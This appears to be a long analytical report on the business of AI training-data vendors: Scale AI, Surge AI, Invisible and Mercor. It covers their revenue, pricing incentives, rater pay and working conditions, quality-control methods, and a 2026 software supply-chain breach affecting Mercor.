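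The cost depends mainly on how steadily the lab can keep people busy. Suppose a vendor bills $100 an hour for an expert and pays the expert $50. A lab that employs the expert at the same wage, plus 30% for benefits and taxes, pays $65 an hour, including idle hours. Employment is cheaper only if the expert has useful work for more than 65% of those hours. That may be realistic for programmers, whom labs need constantly, but probably not for a specialist in maritime law whose project lasts three weeks.

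Employees should also produce better data in some respects. They can ask the researchers what an ambiguous instruction means, see whether their work improved the model, and say that a task is badly designed without risking a contract. A salary doesn't reward them for hurrying as a unit price does. But it doesn't directly reward care either, and a lab can't threaten to take the work elsewhere as easily when it employs its own raters.

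Meta's experience shows that bringing data labelling in-house does not guarantee willing workers. In June 2026, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta had drafted elite engineers to label data, that the 6,500-person unit was in open revolt, and that even the chief technology officer had called the reorganisation "atrocious". Engineers who know a subject well can write difficult tasks that few contractors could. But an engineer who resents the assignment may do it no more carefully than a contractor under time pressure, and labelling takes expensive engineers away from engineering.

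Meta did this a year after buying nearly half of Scale, whose main business was supplying people to label data. Owning a large share of a vendor did not remove its need for other sources of data. Meta may have wanted skills that Scale lacked, or the tasks may have been too sensitive to give to any outsider. It may also have had engineers to spare.

### The layoffs and the claim of monthly growth

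In July 2025, a month after the deal, Scale laid off 200 full-time employees, about 14% of its workforce, and ended contracts with 500 contractors, according to OODA Loop, a technology and security news site. Most of the laid-off employees had worked in the data-labelling business. In a memo to staff, Droege said that Scale had expanded its generative AI teams too quickly, creating "too many layers" and confusion about their mission. He also cited "shifts in market demand".

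The same memo is Scale's clearest acknowledgement that customers had pulled back. Droege wrote that the new structure would help Scale "win back customers that have slowed down work with us", according to The American Bazaar. CNBC and Bloomberg both saw the memo, so it is better evidence than the unnamed sources' accounts of individual customers, though it doesn't name the customers.

Scale's public statements soon became much more positive. In September, Droege said the company had "grown every single month since the deal happened", according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege*. In November, Scale's finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, told CNBC that the data business had also grown every month and that Scale still did business with "all our customers", including all the major AI labs, but he would not name them. Scale's website listed Meta as a customer but not OpenAI, Google or xAI, none of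 which responded to CNBC.

Monthly growth does not by itself mean that Scale had recovered. For example, a business that earned $70 million in May and $45 million in June, when customers left, could then grow by 5% a month and still earn only about $57 million in November. The phrase "all our customers" also doesn't show how much each was buying, since a lab that had cut its orders by 95% would still be a customer.

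In its later review of 2025, Scale went further, saying that its data business had grown strongly over the year, had performed best in the second half, and was "now profitable". If that is accurate, new orders more than replaced the ones Scale lost. Meta could account for this almost alone. If it spent the full $450 million a year, that would be $37.5 million a month, more than twice the $16.7 million Google had planned to spend. Meta's actual spending is not public, and some of the $450 million would have replaced what it was already buying.

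### How much Scale earned in 2025

Published figures for Scale's revenue in 2025 differ by a factor of two, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Just under $1 billion | Scale, to Forbes, May 2026 | Revenue for the year |
| Over $1 billion | Scale's review of 2025 | New business, which may bring in revenue later |
| $1 billion | Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* | An annual rate |
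| $2 billion | Newcomer, June 2025 | What people expected before the deal |
| About $2 billion | Komo, an online directory | Revenue for the year, supposedly |

Scale told Forbes that it had brought in $2.5 billion in its entire history. It brought in $870 million in 2024, so it could not have brought in $2 billion in 2025, because the two years would add up to $2.87 billion. Komo's figure is probably the old forecast presented as a result. The lifetime total also supports the lower estimate for 2024. If revenue had been $1.4 billion that year, as some outsiders believed, only about $100 million would remain for all earlier years.

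The best available figure for Scale's revenue, just under $1 billion, comes from a company statement to a magazine, which is weaker evidence than audited accounts. It implies growth of up to 15%, compared with the 160% Scale reported for 2024. The shortfall of about $1 billion against Scale's forecast is not a fair measure of the revenue it lost because of the Meta deal, since Scale had also missed its more modest forecast the year before. Still, Scale grew far less than the doubling people had expected, in a year when labs were spending heavily on data.

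### A company that depends less on labs

Droege began shifting investment from data labelling to applications, which are AI software built for a particular company or government body. He told Axios in September 2025 that applications brought in $200 million to $300 million. Subtracting this from the 2025 total leaves roughly $700 million to $800 million for data. If Meta paid the full $450 million in a year when the data business was that size, it would supply more than half of that business's revenue. Google supplied 17% of the whole company's revenue in 2024.

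Scale grew partly through government contracts. The US Army signed a $99 million contract with Scale in August 2025, and the Pentagon followed in September with an agreement worth up to $100 million. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised that agreement to $500 million, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Dan Tadross, who runs Scale's public sector business, said the department had been "pushing the limits" of the original contract. The $500 million is probably also a ceiling, so Scale may earn less. The Pentagon does not compete with Meta to build chatbots. Scale's software helps the military sift data and make decisions.

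In July 2026 Scale appointed Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as its permanent chief executive, and he took over on 10 August. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, notes that his experience is in selling to businesses rather than in model research, and that applications were on course to overtake data within 18 months.

Scale's own targets also suggest that its data business is shrinking. It expected applications revenue to roughly double in 2026, to between $400 million and $600 million. Faisal reports a total revenue target of more than $1 billion. If Scale only just reaches that target, its data business will bring in $400 million to $600 million, well below the year before. This is a rough calculation from rounded company statements, and Scale may comfortably beat its target. But if data revenue falls that far,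 Meta's maximum commitment would cover most or all of it. Scale would then be selling data mainly to its part-owner, with little pressure from other labs to keep the quality high.

### The December 2026 cuts

On 3 December 2026, Business Insider reported that Scale had laid off people from its frontier data team, which works with labs to refine and evaluate their models. Scale confirmed the restructuring but not the number of layoffs. According to Faisal, a person familiar with the matter put it at dozens. Scale's full-time workforce had already fallen from roughly 1,500 when Meta invested to about 1,300 by mid-2026.

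Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said that the company was "continuing to invest in our frontier data business" and was reorganising the team around what labs and businesses now needed. That may be true, since moving from large volumes of ordinary labels to specialised evaluation could require different people. Scale had also split its generative AI and data unit into five specialised areas. But if many of its biggest former customers had returned, Scale would probably have expanded this team rather than cut it.

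It is unconfirmed whether Google or OpenAI has resumed buying training data from Scale. Faisal lists both among the labs that the frontier data team helps, but doesn't say whether their orders are current or past. Osborne referred only to "our AI lab and enterprise customers".

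## Surge AI and Invisible: selling managed quality

Surge AI earned more than Scale AI in 2024 while charging considerably more for similar work. Both Surge and Invisible, a smaller San Francisco company, sell a managed service, in which the vendor recruits the raters, runs the project, checks the results and delivers finished data. Surge also offers to help customers decide what to evaluate and what counts as good performance. A lab that buys this way has less to manage but sees less of the work, so it depends more on the vendor's own measures of quality.

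### Surge's revenue and customers

Edwin Chen founded Surge in 2020 after a decade at companies including Google, Facebook and Twitter. In *Surge*, Chen (2020) recalls waiting three months for outside vendors to label 10,000 rows of text and finding that half the labels were "complete spam". In-house labellers were also slow and often did poor work, but he found the outside vendors even worse. He promised customers both quality and speed, which are hard to combine when raters work to a deadline.

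Surge's first lab customers included OpenAI, from 2021, and Anthropic, from 2022, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors. For OpenAI, Surge built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems for training and testing language models. For Anthropic, it collected human feedback to train and evaluate the chatbot Claude.

Contrary Research says Surge reported revenue of $1.2 billion for 2024, but Surge has published no audited accounts. Sacra's *Surge AI* treats the same figure as an estimated annual rate, so revenue for the calendar year may have been lower. Sacra attributes the growth mainly to about 12 labs, which would put the average account at up to $100 million a year. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, about an eighth of the reported total, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. No single lab seems to dominate Surge's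 revenue the way one customer dominates Innodata's, but losing any of the large ones would hurt. Surge's other customers include the US Army, the US Air Force and Chinese labs.

As of August 2026, Surge had published no revenue figure for any year after 2024. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025, but the origin of that number is unclear. It would mean that revenue grew about 17% in a year when several labs were moving work away from Scale.

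Surge grew without outside investors. In July 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Surge had hired advisers to raise money for the first time, at a $15 billion valuation (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By September, Forbes estimated that Surge was worth $24 billion, and talks had reached a $30 billion valuation. Contrary Research found no sign by August 2026 that the deal had closed. Sacra nevertheless lists $1 billion of funding for 2025, which is probably the amount Surge hoped to raise.

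Chen argues that having no venture investors improves Surge's work. In June 2026 he told Every (2026), a technology publication, that Surge did not have to show a board rising numbers every month and could think about the long term. A company in that position can more easily turn down a rushed order. But Chen still has a reason to cut costs, because he owns 75% of Surge and three quarters of any money it saves on checking is in effect his.

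Surge has lost customers despite selling quality. Cohere, an AI developer, saw "big lifts" in its models' performance from Surge's data, but dropped the company in 2023 and moved the work in-house. OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 but kept its contracts with Mercor and Invisible. OpenAI's reasons are not public, but price may have been one, or it may have needed skills that the other vendors could supply more easily.

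### Raters and the cost of testing them

Surge recruits raters through DataAnnotation, a subsidiary whose website does not mention Surge. The company did not answer when asked in 2023 whether it owned DataAnnotation. It has attributed its secrecy to clients' demands for confidentiality and, in 2025, to being too busy to discuss its work.

The size of Surge AI's workforce is uncertain. Contrary Research reports more than a million gig workers in 50 countries, while Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge* reports about 50,000 expert contractors. Surge AI's job advert *Data Scientist* describes "an elite workforce based in the US". The million may include everyone who has registered, and the advert is undated and may be old. A lab that pays extra for elite workers would want to know which of these groups is doing its work.

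DataAnnotation's pay is high for the industry. In August 2026 it advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for engineers, lawyers, doctors and finance specialists. Two years earlier, Scale's listings offered specialists about $30 to $60. The advertised rates don't account for any unpaid time.

Applicants first take tests that resemble the job. This is a sensible way to select people, but applicants may bear most of the cost. If a test is unpaid, takes two hours, and one applicant in ten passes (the length and pass rate are invented), applicants spend 20 hours for each rater the vendor gains. At $25 an hour, that time is worth $500. The vendor can make the test longer or harder for almost no money, and the lab gets better raters.

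Accepted raters can also spend time without being paid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, covers complaints about waiting for work, unpaid training, unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work. The report looks at the industry rather than Surge in particular, but unclear metrics and lost access matter for any vendor that scores raters in secret. A rater who doesn't know why others lost their accounts has good reason to give the answer a checker would expect, even when a different answer is better.

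In May 2025 the Clarkson Law Firm filed a class action in San Francisco, accusing Surge of misclassifying employees as contractors and owing them "millions" in unpaid wages. The suit also names Chen as a defendant. Surge says the suit has no merit, and the case was still open when Contrary Research described it. If the raters win, Surge would probably have to pay for benefits and for more of the time that contractors now spend unpaid, which would make strict selection more expensive.

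### How Surge measures quality

Surge starts by choosing raters, and a lab can specify a narrow profile, such as a practising tax accountant or a native speaker of one dialect. Surge then tracks each rater's accuracy on golden questions, agreement with other raters, and trust score, according to Sacra. Sacra's *Surge Displacing Scale in RLHF* adds that the software automatically reassigns weak work. Surge also uses manual review and machine learning, and Chen has described collecting thousands of signals about workers and projects, according to Video Highlight's *The $1B Al company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*.

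Surge's small staff cannot do much of this checking. *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*, in Lenny's Newsletter, puts the number of employees below 100, and the highest count is 250, including part-timers and consultants. If half of the $1.2 billion went to raters at an average of $40 an hour, it would pay for 15 million hours of work. Even 250 people working 2,000 hours each would have only one hour for every 30 hours of rating, and they also have to write software and deal with customers. Software and contractors must therefore do most of the checking, so the quality of the contractors who review others' work matters a great deal.

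Surge AI has publicly criticised inter-rater reliability, one of the measures it uses. The company's *The Pitfalls of Inter-Rater Reliability in Data Labeling and Machine Learning* gives the example of a logic puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. When asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one, about 80% of people wrongly answer that it is impossible to tell. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her.

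When most raters get the puzzle wrong, a vendor that trusts the majority will record the wrong answer and mark down the raters who solved it. Hiring more raters makes this worse. If each rater has a 20% chance of being right and the rest all make the same mistake, the majority of three raters is right about 10% of the time, and the majority of five only about 6%.

The post describes two other problems. Raters who share an office and know that the vendor scores them on agreement may coordinate their answers. And on questions of taste, disagreement can be useful information. Surge asked five raters whether two tweets were funny. Two of them liked the first tweet and nobody liked the second, but a majority vote would give both the same label. Surge recommends training on the average score instead. (It puts the first tweet at 66% funny, although two votes out of five make 40%.)

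Surge still tracks agreement between raters, which it accepts as a useful measure for simple questions with clear answers. It has not published the formula for its trust scores, so we don't know how much weight agreement has on difficult or subjective tasks. If the weight is high, raters on those tasks face the pressure to conform that Surge warns about.

For writing, Chen wants to replace simple checks with judgments by people with good taste. In Transcripts Wiki's *Edwin Chen on AI Data Quality*, he complains that most vendors would accept a poem if it had eight lines and contained the word "moon", while Surge asks whether it is surprising and full of imagery. He told Every that some models put a metaphor in every sentence, probably because training had rewarded literary language. Surge's Hemingway-bench therefore has expert writers judge whole pieces of model writing.

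An expert who reads a whole poem is harder to fool than a program that counts lines. But someone still has to decide which experts have good taste, and the vendor has no answer key to check them against. If Surge compares the experts with one another, it is again measuring agreement. If a senior reviewer decides, the lab is paying for that reviewer's taste. That may be what the lab wants, provided it knows who the reviewer is and has read some of the work they approved.

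### Who has tested the claims

In its best-known demonstrations, Surge found faults in other people's data. In 2022 it reported that 30% of the labels in GoEmotions, Google's set of 58,000 Reddit comments, were wrong. Google had used raters in India, some of whom took American slang and sarcasm literally, labelling "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love, for example. Surge also reported errors in 36% of HellaSwag, a popular test for language models. The examples are convincing and support choosing raters who know the culture behind a text. But Surge, which sells relabelling, judged the errors itself, and mistakes in Google's data do not show how many there are in Surge's.

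Its training experiments are better evidence because they measure what the data do to a model. On its blog, Surge AI reports these results from 2026:

| Model and training data | Reported gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A small model, 1,000 expert-written rubrics | 10.1 on MultiChallenge, 8.5 on AdvancedIF |
| Kimi K2.7, 1,700 coding tasks | 20.0 on SWE-Marathon, 12.4 on DeepSWE, 7.6 on Terminal-Bench 4 |
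| Qwen3.5, simulated office and tool-use tasks | 9.6 on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-Bench |

Other organisations wrote most of these tests, so Surge could not have just trained the models to pass its own tests. AdvancedIF is an exception, since Surge built it with Meta. The results suggest that models learn something useful from the data, but showing that the data are worth a higher price would require a comparison with a cheaper vendor. For example, a lab could spend $100,000 on 1,000 rubrics at $100 each and the same amount on 5,000 at $20 each, then train a copy of the same model on each set and see which improved more. Surge's summaries don't include such a comparison.

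Buyers have tested parts of the claim. Meta's AdvancedIF project used human-written rubrics to reward a model for following instructions and improved its performance by 13%, although this figure also comes from Surge's summary. Microsoft used Surge's raters to compare its MAI-Thinking-1 model with others. When OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in mid-2026, both reported results on GDP.pdf, Surge's test of reading professional documents. OpenAI had reportedly stopped buying from Surge by then. The labs evidently consider these tests worth using, but a good public test of 100 or 200 questions is weak evidence of the quality of the thousandth batch of preference data, which far fewer people will inspect.

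The benchmarks also give Surge a conflict of interest. Contrary Research notes that a vendor whose test reveals a weakness is the natural supplier of the data to fix it, so Surge gains from designing tests that models fail, especially in areas where it has data to sell. The tests can still be fair, and measuring models' real weaknesses is sensible, but a lab that buys the data should judge the improvement with a test that Surge did not write.

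The strongest evidence of Surge's quality may be that Google and Meta, which can afford to compare vendors, have each paid it more than $100 million in a year, although other customers left after seeing the results. Surge pitches to the researchers who will use the data, and its Google contract began with a two-hour call with one of them. Researchers can see whether a model improves, while a purchasing department mostly sees prices and delivery dates.

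### Invisible's processes and customers

Invisible came to AI from business outsourcing. According to Sacra, its breakthrough was a job for the delivery company DoorDash in 2020, when lockdowns had disrupted traditional outsourcing firms and DoorDash needed to add restaurant menus quickly. OpenAI hired Invisible in 2022 to help fine-tune its models, and contracts with Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere followed.

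Invisible combines software that organises, cleans and labels data with a marketplace of experts, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data provider Invisible raises $100M* (2025). Another of its tools, Synapse, automates sequences of tasks. On the World Economic Forum's *Invisible Technologies* page, the company says it adds human expertise where a job needs it.

This kind of service can split a job into steps. For a restaurant menu, the steps might be finding the current menu, copying out the dishes, entering the prices, sorting the dishes into categories and checking the finished page. Software can do the copying, and people handle whatever it cannot read. A job for a lab can be divided in a similar way, with one person writing a question, a specialist answering it, another checking the facts and an editor grading the style. The vendor needs expensive experts only for the steps that require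 them, and can tell which step is causing errors.

Each step can look good even when the result does not. If five steps are each 98% accurate and errors are independent, only about 90% of finished items are free of errors (0.98⁵). A reviewer who checks only the facts may also pass an answer that is accurate but useless. A lab buying this service should therefore set its accuracy target for the finished item, not for each step.

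Invisible does not publish its prices, and it is unclear whether it charges labs by the hour, by the item or by the outcome. Charging for menus by the hour or by the item would create the same incentives as it does for labels. The customer would come closest to getting what it wants by paying only for menus that go live and draw no complaints. Labs would find it much harder to write a contract based on outcomes, because a model's improvement also depends on its design, the other training data and the researchers' decisions. Few vendors would accept payment that depended on all of these.

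Invisible is far smaller than Surge. Its revenue was $134 million in 2024, more than 48 times the 2020 figure. Pulse 2.0's *Invisible Technologies* reports that revenue more than doubled from 2023. Sacra puts Invisible's profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation at about $15 million, or 11% of revenue. A 10% price cut across all customers would remove $13.4 million of that profit unless Invisible also cut costs.

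In September 2025 Invisible raised $100 million at a valuation of more than $2 billion, in a round led by Vanara Capital. Fenwick, the law firm that represented Invisible, confirmed the amount and the lead investor. Invisible planned to spend the money on hiring and software. Unlike Surge, it now has outside shareholders who expect a return.

In *Invisible Technologies raises $100M to make AI work in the enterprise*, Invisible's chief executive, Fitzpatrick (2025), lists Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the food delivery company Grubhub and the Charlotte Hornets basketball team as customers. The company has helped the Hornets assess draft picks, automated part of the supply chain of the luggage maker Swiss Gear, and worked on naval simulations with the defence contractor SAIC. It also claims to have helped improve models for more than 80% of the top AI companies, but does not say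 how it decided which companies count as top.

These other customers should make Invisible less vulnerable than Surge to a lab's change of plan. It is unclear by how much, because Invisible has not published the share of its revenue that comes from labs, and Sacra credits its recent growth to large human-feedback contracts. A customer such as a basketball team is unlikely to replace OpenAI's spending. But Invisible may find it easier to keep good workers, because people who check data for both businesses and labs still have work when a lab pauses a project.

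### What a premium price changes

Surge charges between 50% more and ten times as much as its competitors, according to Contrary Research. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) puts its prices at two to five times Scale's. Neither company publishes a price list, and part of the price difference may reflect harder tasks. Surge charges by the project, and Sacra's *Surge Embedded in Frontier Labs' Workflows* describes long-term contracts with extra charges for usage. A long contract gives Surge time to train and keep raters. The usage charges also mean Surge earns more when a lab orders another round of review, whether or not the lab needs one.

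The effect of a higher price depends on what the vendor does with the money. The table uses the earlier invented example of a $30 comparison, which raters can do carefully in 45 minutes or hurriedly in 30. The price doubles in the second and third columns. In the second, the vendor also doubles raters' pay and spending on checks, while in the third it keeps the difference. In each case the lab will place ten more orders of the same size unless it becomes unhappy and leaves.

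| | Standard price | Premium spent on pay and checks | Premium kept as profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per comparison | $30 | $60 | $60 |
| Profit with careful work | $9.10 | $18.20 | $39.10 |
| Profit with hurried work | $13.20 | $26.40 | $43.20 |
| Immediate gain from hurrying | $4.10 | $8.20 | $4.10 |
| Added risk of losing the lab that cancels the gain | 4.5 points | 4.5 points | About 1 point |

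Spending the premium on raters attracts more capable people, but in this example the vendor still has just as much incentive to rush them. If the vendor keeps the premium as profit, it has more reason to keep the lab's business, but the raters don't improve. Surge's advertised pay and its claim to have been profitable almost from the start suggest that it does some of both.

Cheaper vendors also use most of Surge's known quality measures. Scale, for example, had golden questions, confidence scores and human reviewers. Surge seems to apply them more strictly, to people it chooses more carefully and pays better. That can improve the data a great deal without changing what the vendor is trying to maximise. Having experts judge whole pieces of writing, or training a model on the data to test it, is a more fundamental change, because a vendor cannot do well on these tests just by making its raters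 agree. Cheaper vendors could adopt them too, and Surge has not said how much of its ordinary work it tests in either way.

The premium also did not prevent mistakes like those that embarrassed Scale. In July 2025, two documents for Surge's raters leaked. One was a set of safety guidelines in a Google Doc that someone had accidentally made public, and the other was a list of websites to use or avoid when training Claude.

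Whether a premium is worth paying depends largely on how cheaply the lab can recognise bad work. Suppose a cheap vendor charges $30 an item and half its items are bad, while a premium vendor charges $90 and all its items are good. If a lab employee can sort good from bad for $10 an item, each good item from the cheap vendor costs $80, which is less than the premium vendor's price. If sorting an item takes an hour of a specialist's time at $50, each good item from the cheap vendor costs $160, and the premium vendor is the better choice. But the lab would have to spend the same $50 an item to check whether the premium vendor's work is as good as promised.

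## Mercor: a share of experts' hourly pay

Mercor supplies labs with doctors, lawyers, bankers, programmers and other professionals. Surge and Invisible deliver finished data, but Mercor makes most of its money by billing customers for the hours its experts work, according to *Mercor*, a profile for investors (Kim, 2026). Mercor pays the experts out of that money and keeps the rest.

### From recruiter to data vendor

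Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, school friends from the San Francisco Bay Area, started Mercor in 2023 to find overseas software engineers for American startups. Their first customer paid $500 a week for a developer, and Mercor kept about 30%. The founders matched people by hand at first, using WhatsApp and spreadsheets, then built an AI interviewer that questions each candidate on video for 20 minutes. By February 2025 Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants.

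In early 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, according to *Feeding the machine*, a late-2025 feature in The Verge. Labs were teaching their chatbots to write code, and Scale needed programmers to produce the training data. When the engineers began complaining about missed pay, Foody decided to sell directly to the labs instead of going through Scale.

Scale and Mercor had each been taking a share of the payment for the same work. Suppose a lab paid Scale $100 for an hour of an engineer's work. If Scale kept half (its estimated margin) and Mercor kept 30% of the remaining $50, the engineer would receive $35. A vendor that sold directly to the lab and kept 27%, as Mercor did in 2025, could pay the engineer the same $35 and charge the lab only about $48. Mercor could undercut Scale and still earn about $13 an hour, compared with $15 before.

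Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue grew from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million at the end of 2025, $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion at the end of October. Part of the 2025 growth came while labs were moving work away from Scale.

### How each $100 is split

The best evidence on Mercor's finances comes from documents that reporters saw in July 2026. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. That implies about $361 million for 2025. About 91% of the half-year's revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT.

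A Chinese summary of the same report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and Mercor expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. These are a private company's own figures and have not been publicly audited, and the forecasts come from a company that was trying to raise money.

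Gross revenue is everything that customers spend, including the money Mercor passes on to its experts. A recruitment agency that only introduces people to employers might count just its fee. The table splits $100 of a customer's spending between experts and Mercor at each margin, treating experts' pay as the only direct cost. The last column shows what the customer would pay per hour if the expert received $85, the average hourly pay at Mercor in October 2025, according to Kim.

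| | To experts | Kept by Mercor | Price of an $85 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $73 | $27 | $116 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $67 | $33 | $127 |
| Forecast for 2027 | $54 | $46 | $157 |
| Forecast for 2030 | $44 | $56 | $193 |

On these margins, Mercor kept between $166 million and $203 million of its $614 million. From that it still had to pay for its own staff, offices and software, and for running AI models, on which it spends three times as much as on employees' salaries, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Scale's revenue averaged $435 million per half-year in 2024, and at a margin of about half it would have kept $218 million. Mercor therefore sold about 40% more than Scale had, but probably kept less.

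A separate figure supports the leaked ones. In August 2026 Mercor said it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). If that was two thirds of revenue, customers were paying $6 million a day, or about $2.2 billion a year, close to the $2 billion rate for June.

By the same figure, the average contractor earns about $930 a week, which is only 11 hours of work at $85 an hour. Some work full time for a few weeks and then wait for more work, while others do a few hours in the evening. Foody claims a network of more than five million experts, so well under 1% of them are working for Mercor at any one time.

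Mercor could reach a 56% margin in several ways. It could charge labs more for the same hour, as in the table. It could keep charging labs $116 an hour and cut experts' pay from $85 to about $51. It could also sell products that need fewer hours of expert work per dollar of revenue, such as software or a dataset that several customers buy. Mercor attributes the expected rise to its growing size and a changing mix of business, which suggests the last of these.

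The way Mercor charges also affects which experts it offers. At a 33% margin, it keeps about $74 for each hour worked by a lawyer who earns $150 an hour, but only about $25 for someone who earns $50. It gains when a lab orders highly paid experts, even for tasks that cheaper people could do equally well. Once the lab has agreed an hourly price, however, Mercor gains by finding someone who will do the work for less. A lab that wants experienced people would do better to agree the expert's pay and Mercor's percentage separately, so that a cheaper recruit also lowers the price.

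### Work that stops within days

Mercor's customers can change their plans at short notice, and Mercor passes much of that risk to its contractors. The fullest account is a feature from The Verge based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, most of whom used pseudonyms. A Chinese version by 科技迷M (2026) is titled *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*.

A writer called Katya joined a project in which several hundred people were writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and grading rubrics. Each task took hours, the pay was good and she liked the work. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced it was over. Katya had been counting on the money to rent a flat.

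Her next project offered less work, and at irregular times. Managers would announce on Slack that new tasks would arrive in half an hour, and everyone rushed to do as many as possible before they ran out. A third project was much like the first but paid $8 an hour less. It also required Katya to write questions that the model could not answer, in the same time as before. Almost everyone interviewed said that demands at Mercor rose while time limits and pay fell.

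When raters share a pool of tasks, the faster ones produce more of the data, even if nobody works carelessly. Suppose 50 raters finish three tasks an hour and 50 more careful ones finish two, all drawing from a pool of 500. The tasks run out after two hours, and the faster half of the workforce has done 300 of them, or 60%. If managers then remove the slowest people, as several workers described, that share rises further.

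A vendor paid by the hour earns more from longer tasks, but it may not receive the next order if it looks slow. That is likely why it would shorten its time limits, and it is the same reason behind Sama's quotas for OpenAI.

### Monitoring software and unpaid hours

Mercor requires many contractors to install Insightful, a program that monitors what they do on their computers and times their work to the second. If they type nothing for a few minutes, the program can prompt them to confirm that they are still working, and Mercor may deduct time that it classes as unproductive. Data companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop people from using AI to do the work.

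Software that counts keystrokes can record reading a long document as idle time, so it may penalise one of the most useful things an expert does. Chris, a former television writer who had seen colleagues disappear after going over a time limit, began turning off the software, Insightful, while he read the instructions. If a task still took too long, he stopped the timer and finished it unpaid.

When raters don't record all their hours, a time limit that is too short looks reasonable. Suppose a task takes five hours, the limit is three and a half, and the rater earns $50 an hour. A rater who hides the extra time earns $175, or $35 for each hour worked. Mercor's records show three and a half hours, so its managers have no reason to raise the limit and might even lower it. If the lab is billed by the hour, it gets an hour and a half of expert work without paying for it, and Mercor loses its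 share of the pay for that time.

Another contractor, a retail specialist, responded in a way that harms the data directly. She had to write questions a model would get wrong, and the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful and asked two chatbots how to make her questions harder. She then asked another chatbot whether the result looked machine-written and, if so, to make it sound more human. The lab was paying for a professional's knowledge of where the model fails in real work, but it received another model's guess. It is unclear from one person's account how common this is, but contractors can evidently avoid the monitoring by turning it off.

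Contractors also rarely know which lab they are working for. Managers refer only to "the client", and the contracts forbid anyone who figures it out from telling even their colleagues. This protects labs' secrets, but an expert who thinks a rubric rewards the wrong answer can't tell the researchers who will use it, and has to go through a manager with a deadline approaching.

### Musen and Nova

The largest documented case of a project ending and restarting at lower pay is Musen, which Mercor ran for Meta. Forbes, which spoke to five people on the project, reported that it had about 5,000 workers at its peak, who reviewed video and audio from Reels, the short-video service on Facebook and Instagram.

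On 11 November 2025, Mercor told contractors that the Musen project was ending because of "project scope changes", according to an email seen by Business Insider. (Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, gives this date, a Tuesday, but the contractors in Forbes' account remembered a Wednesday.) Some could no longer open the project's Slack. Within hours, Mercor offered the contractors work on a very similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21.

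The timing surprised contractors because managers had recently told them the work would last until the end of the year. One contractor recalled that managers "kept stressing how happy the client was", according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. The offer explained the lower rate by promising steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. Someone who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need to work more than 39 on Nova to earn the same.

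Mercor told Business Insider that the information was "inaccurate" but declined to identify the errors, according to *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. It also stressed that its work is temporary and organised by project. The contractors had signed up on those terms, but that doesn't explain why pay for similar work suddenly fell by 24%.

It is unclear who gained from the cut. At Mercor's 2025 margin, pay of $21 an hour corresponds to a price of about $28.80, with Mercor keeping $7.80. If the customer kept paying that price for Nova, Mercor would keep $12.80 an hour, a margin of 44%. If Mercor instead lowered the price to keep its usual margin, the customer would pay about $21.90 and Mercor would keep $5.90. Mercor might accept that to stop the customer from taking the work elsewhere.

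By ending one project and opening another, Mercor can lower pay without negotiating with 5,000 people or breaking a promise about the old rate, and it can leave out anyone it does not want back. The customer may lose some of the most capable raters, because those with other work at $18 an hour will probably decline to return. Those who do return know the instructions, but they have also learned that their pay can be cut even when the client is satisfied and the project is extended.

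### The breach of March 2026

Mercor works for several competing labs, so one security failure could expose the secrets of all of them. In March 2026, hackers reached Mercor through its use of LiteLLM, free software that connects programs to AI services.

The attack began when a group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, and used it to obtain the credentials of a LiteLLM maintainer. The group then published two altered versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed them. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), these versions were available for about 40 minutes on 27 March. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that LiteLLM gives the date as 24 March, and LiteLLM is the better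 source on its own releases.

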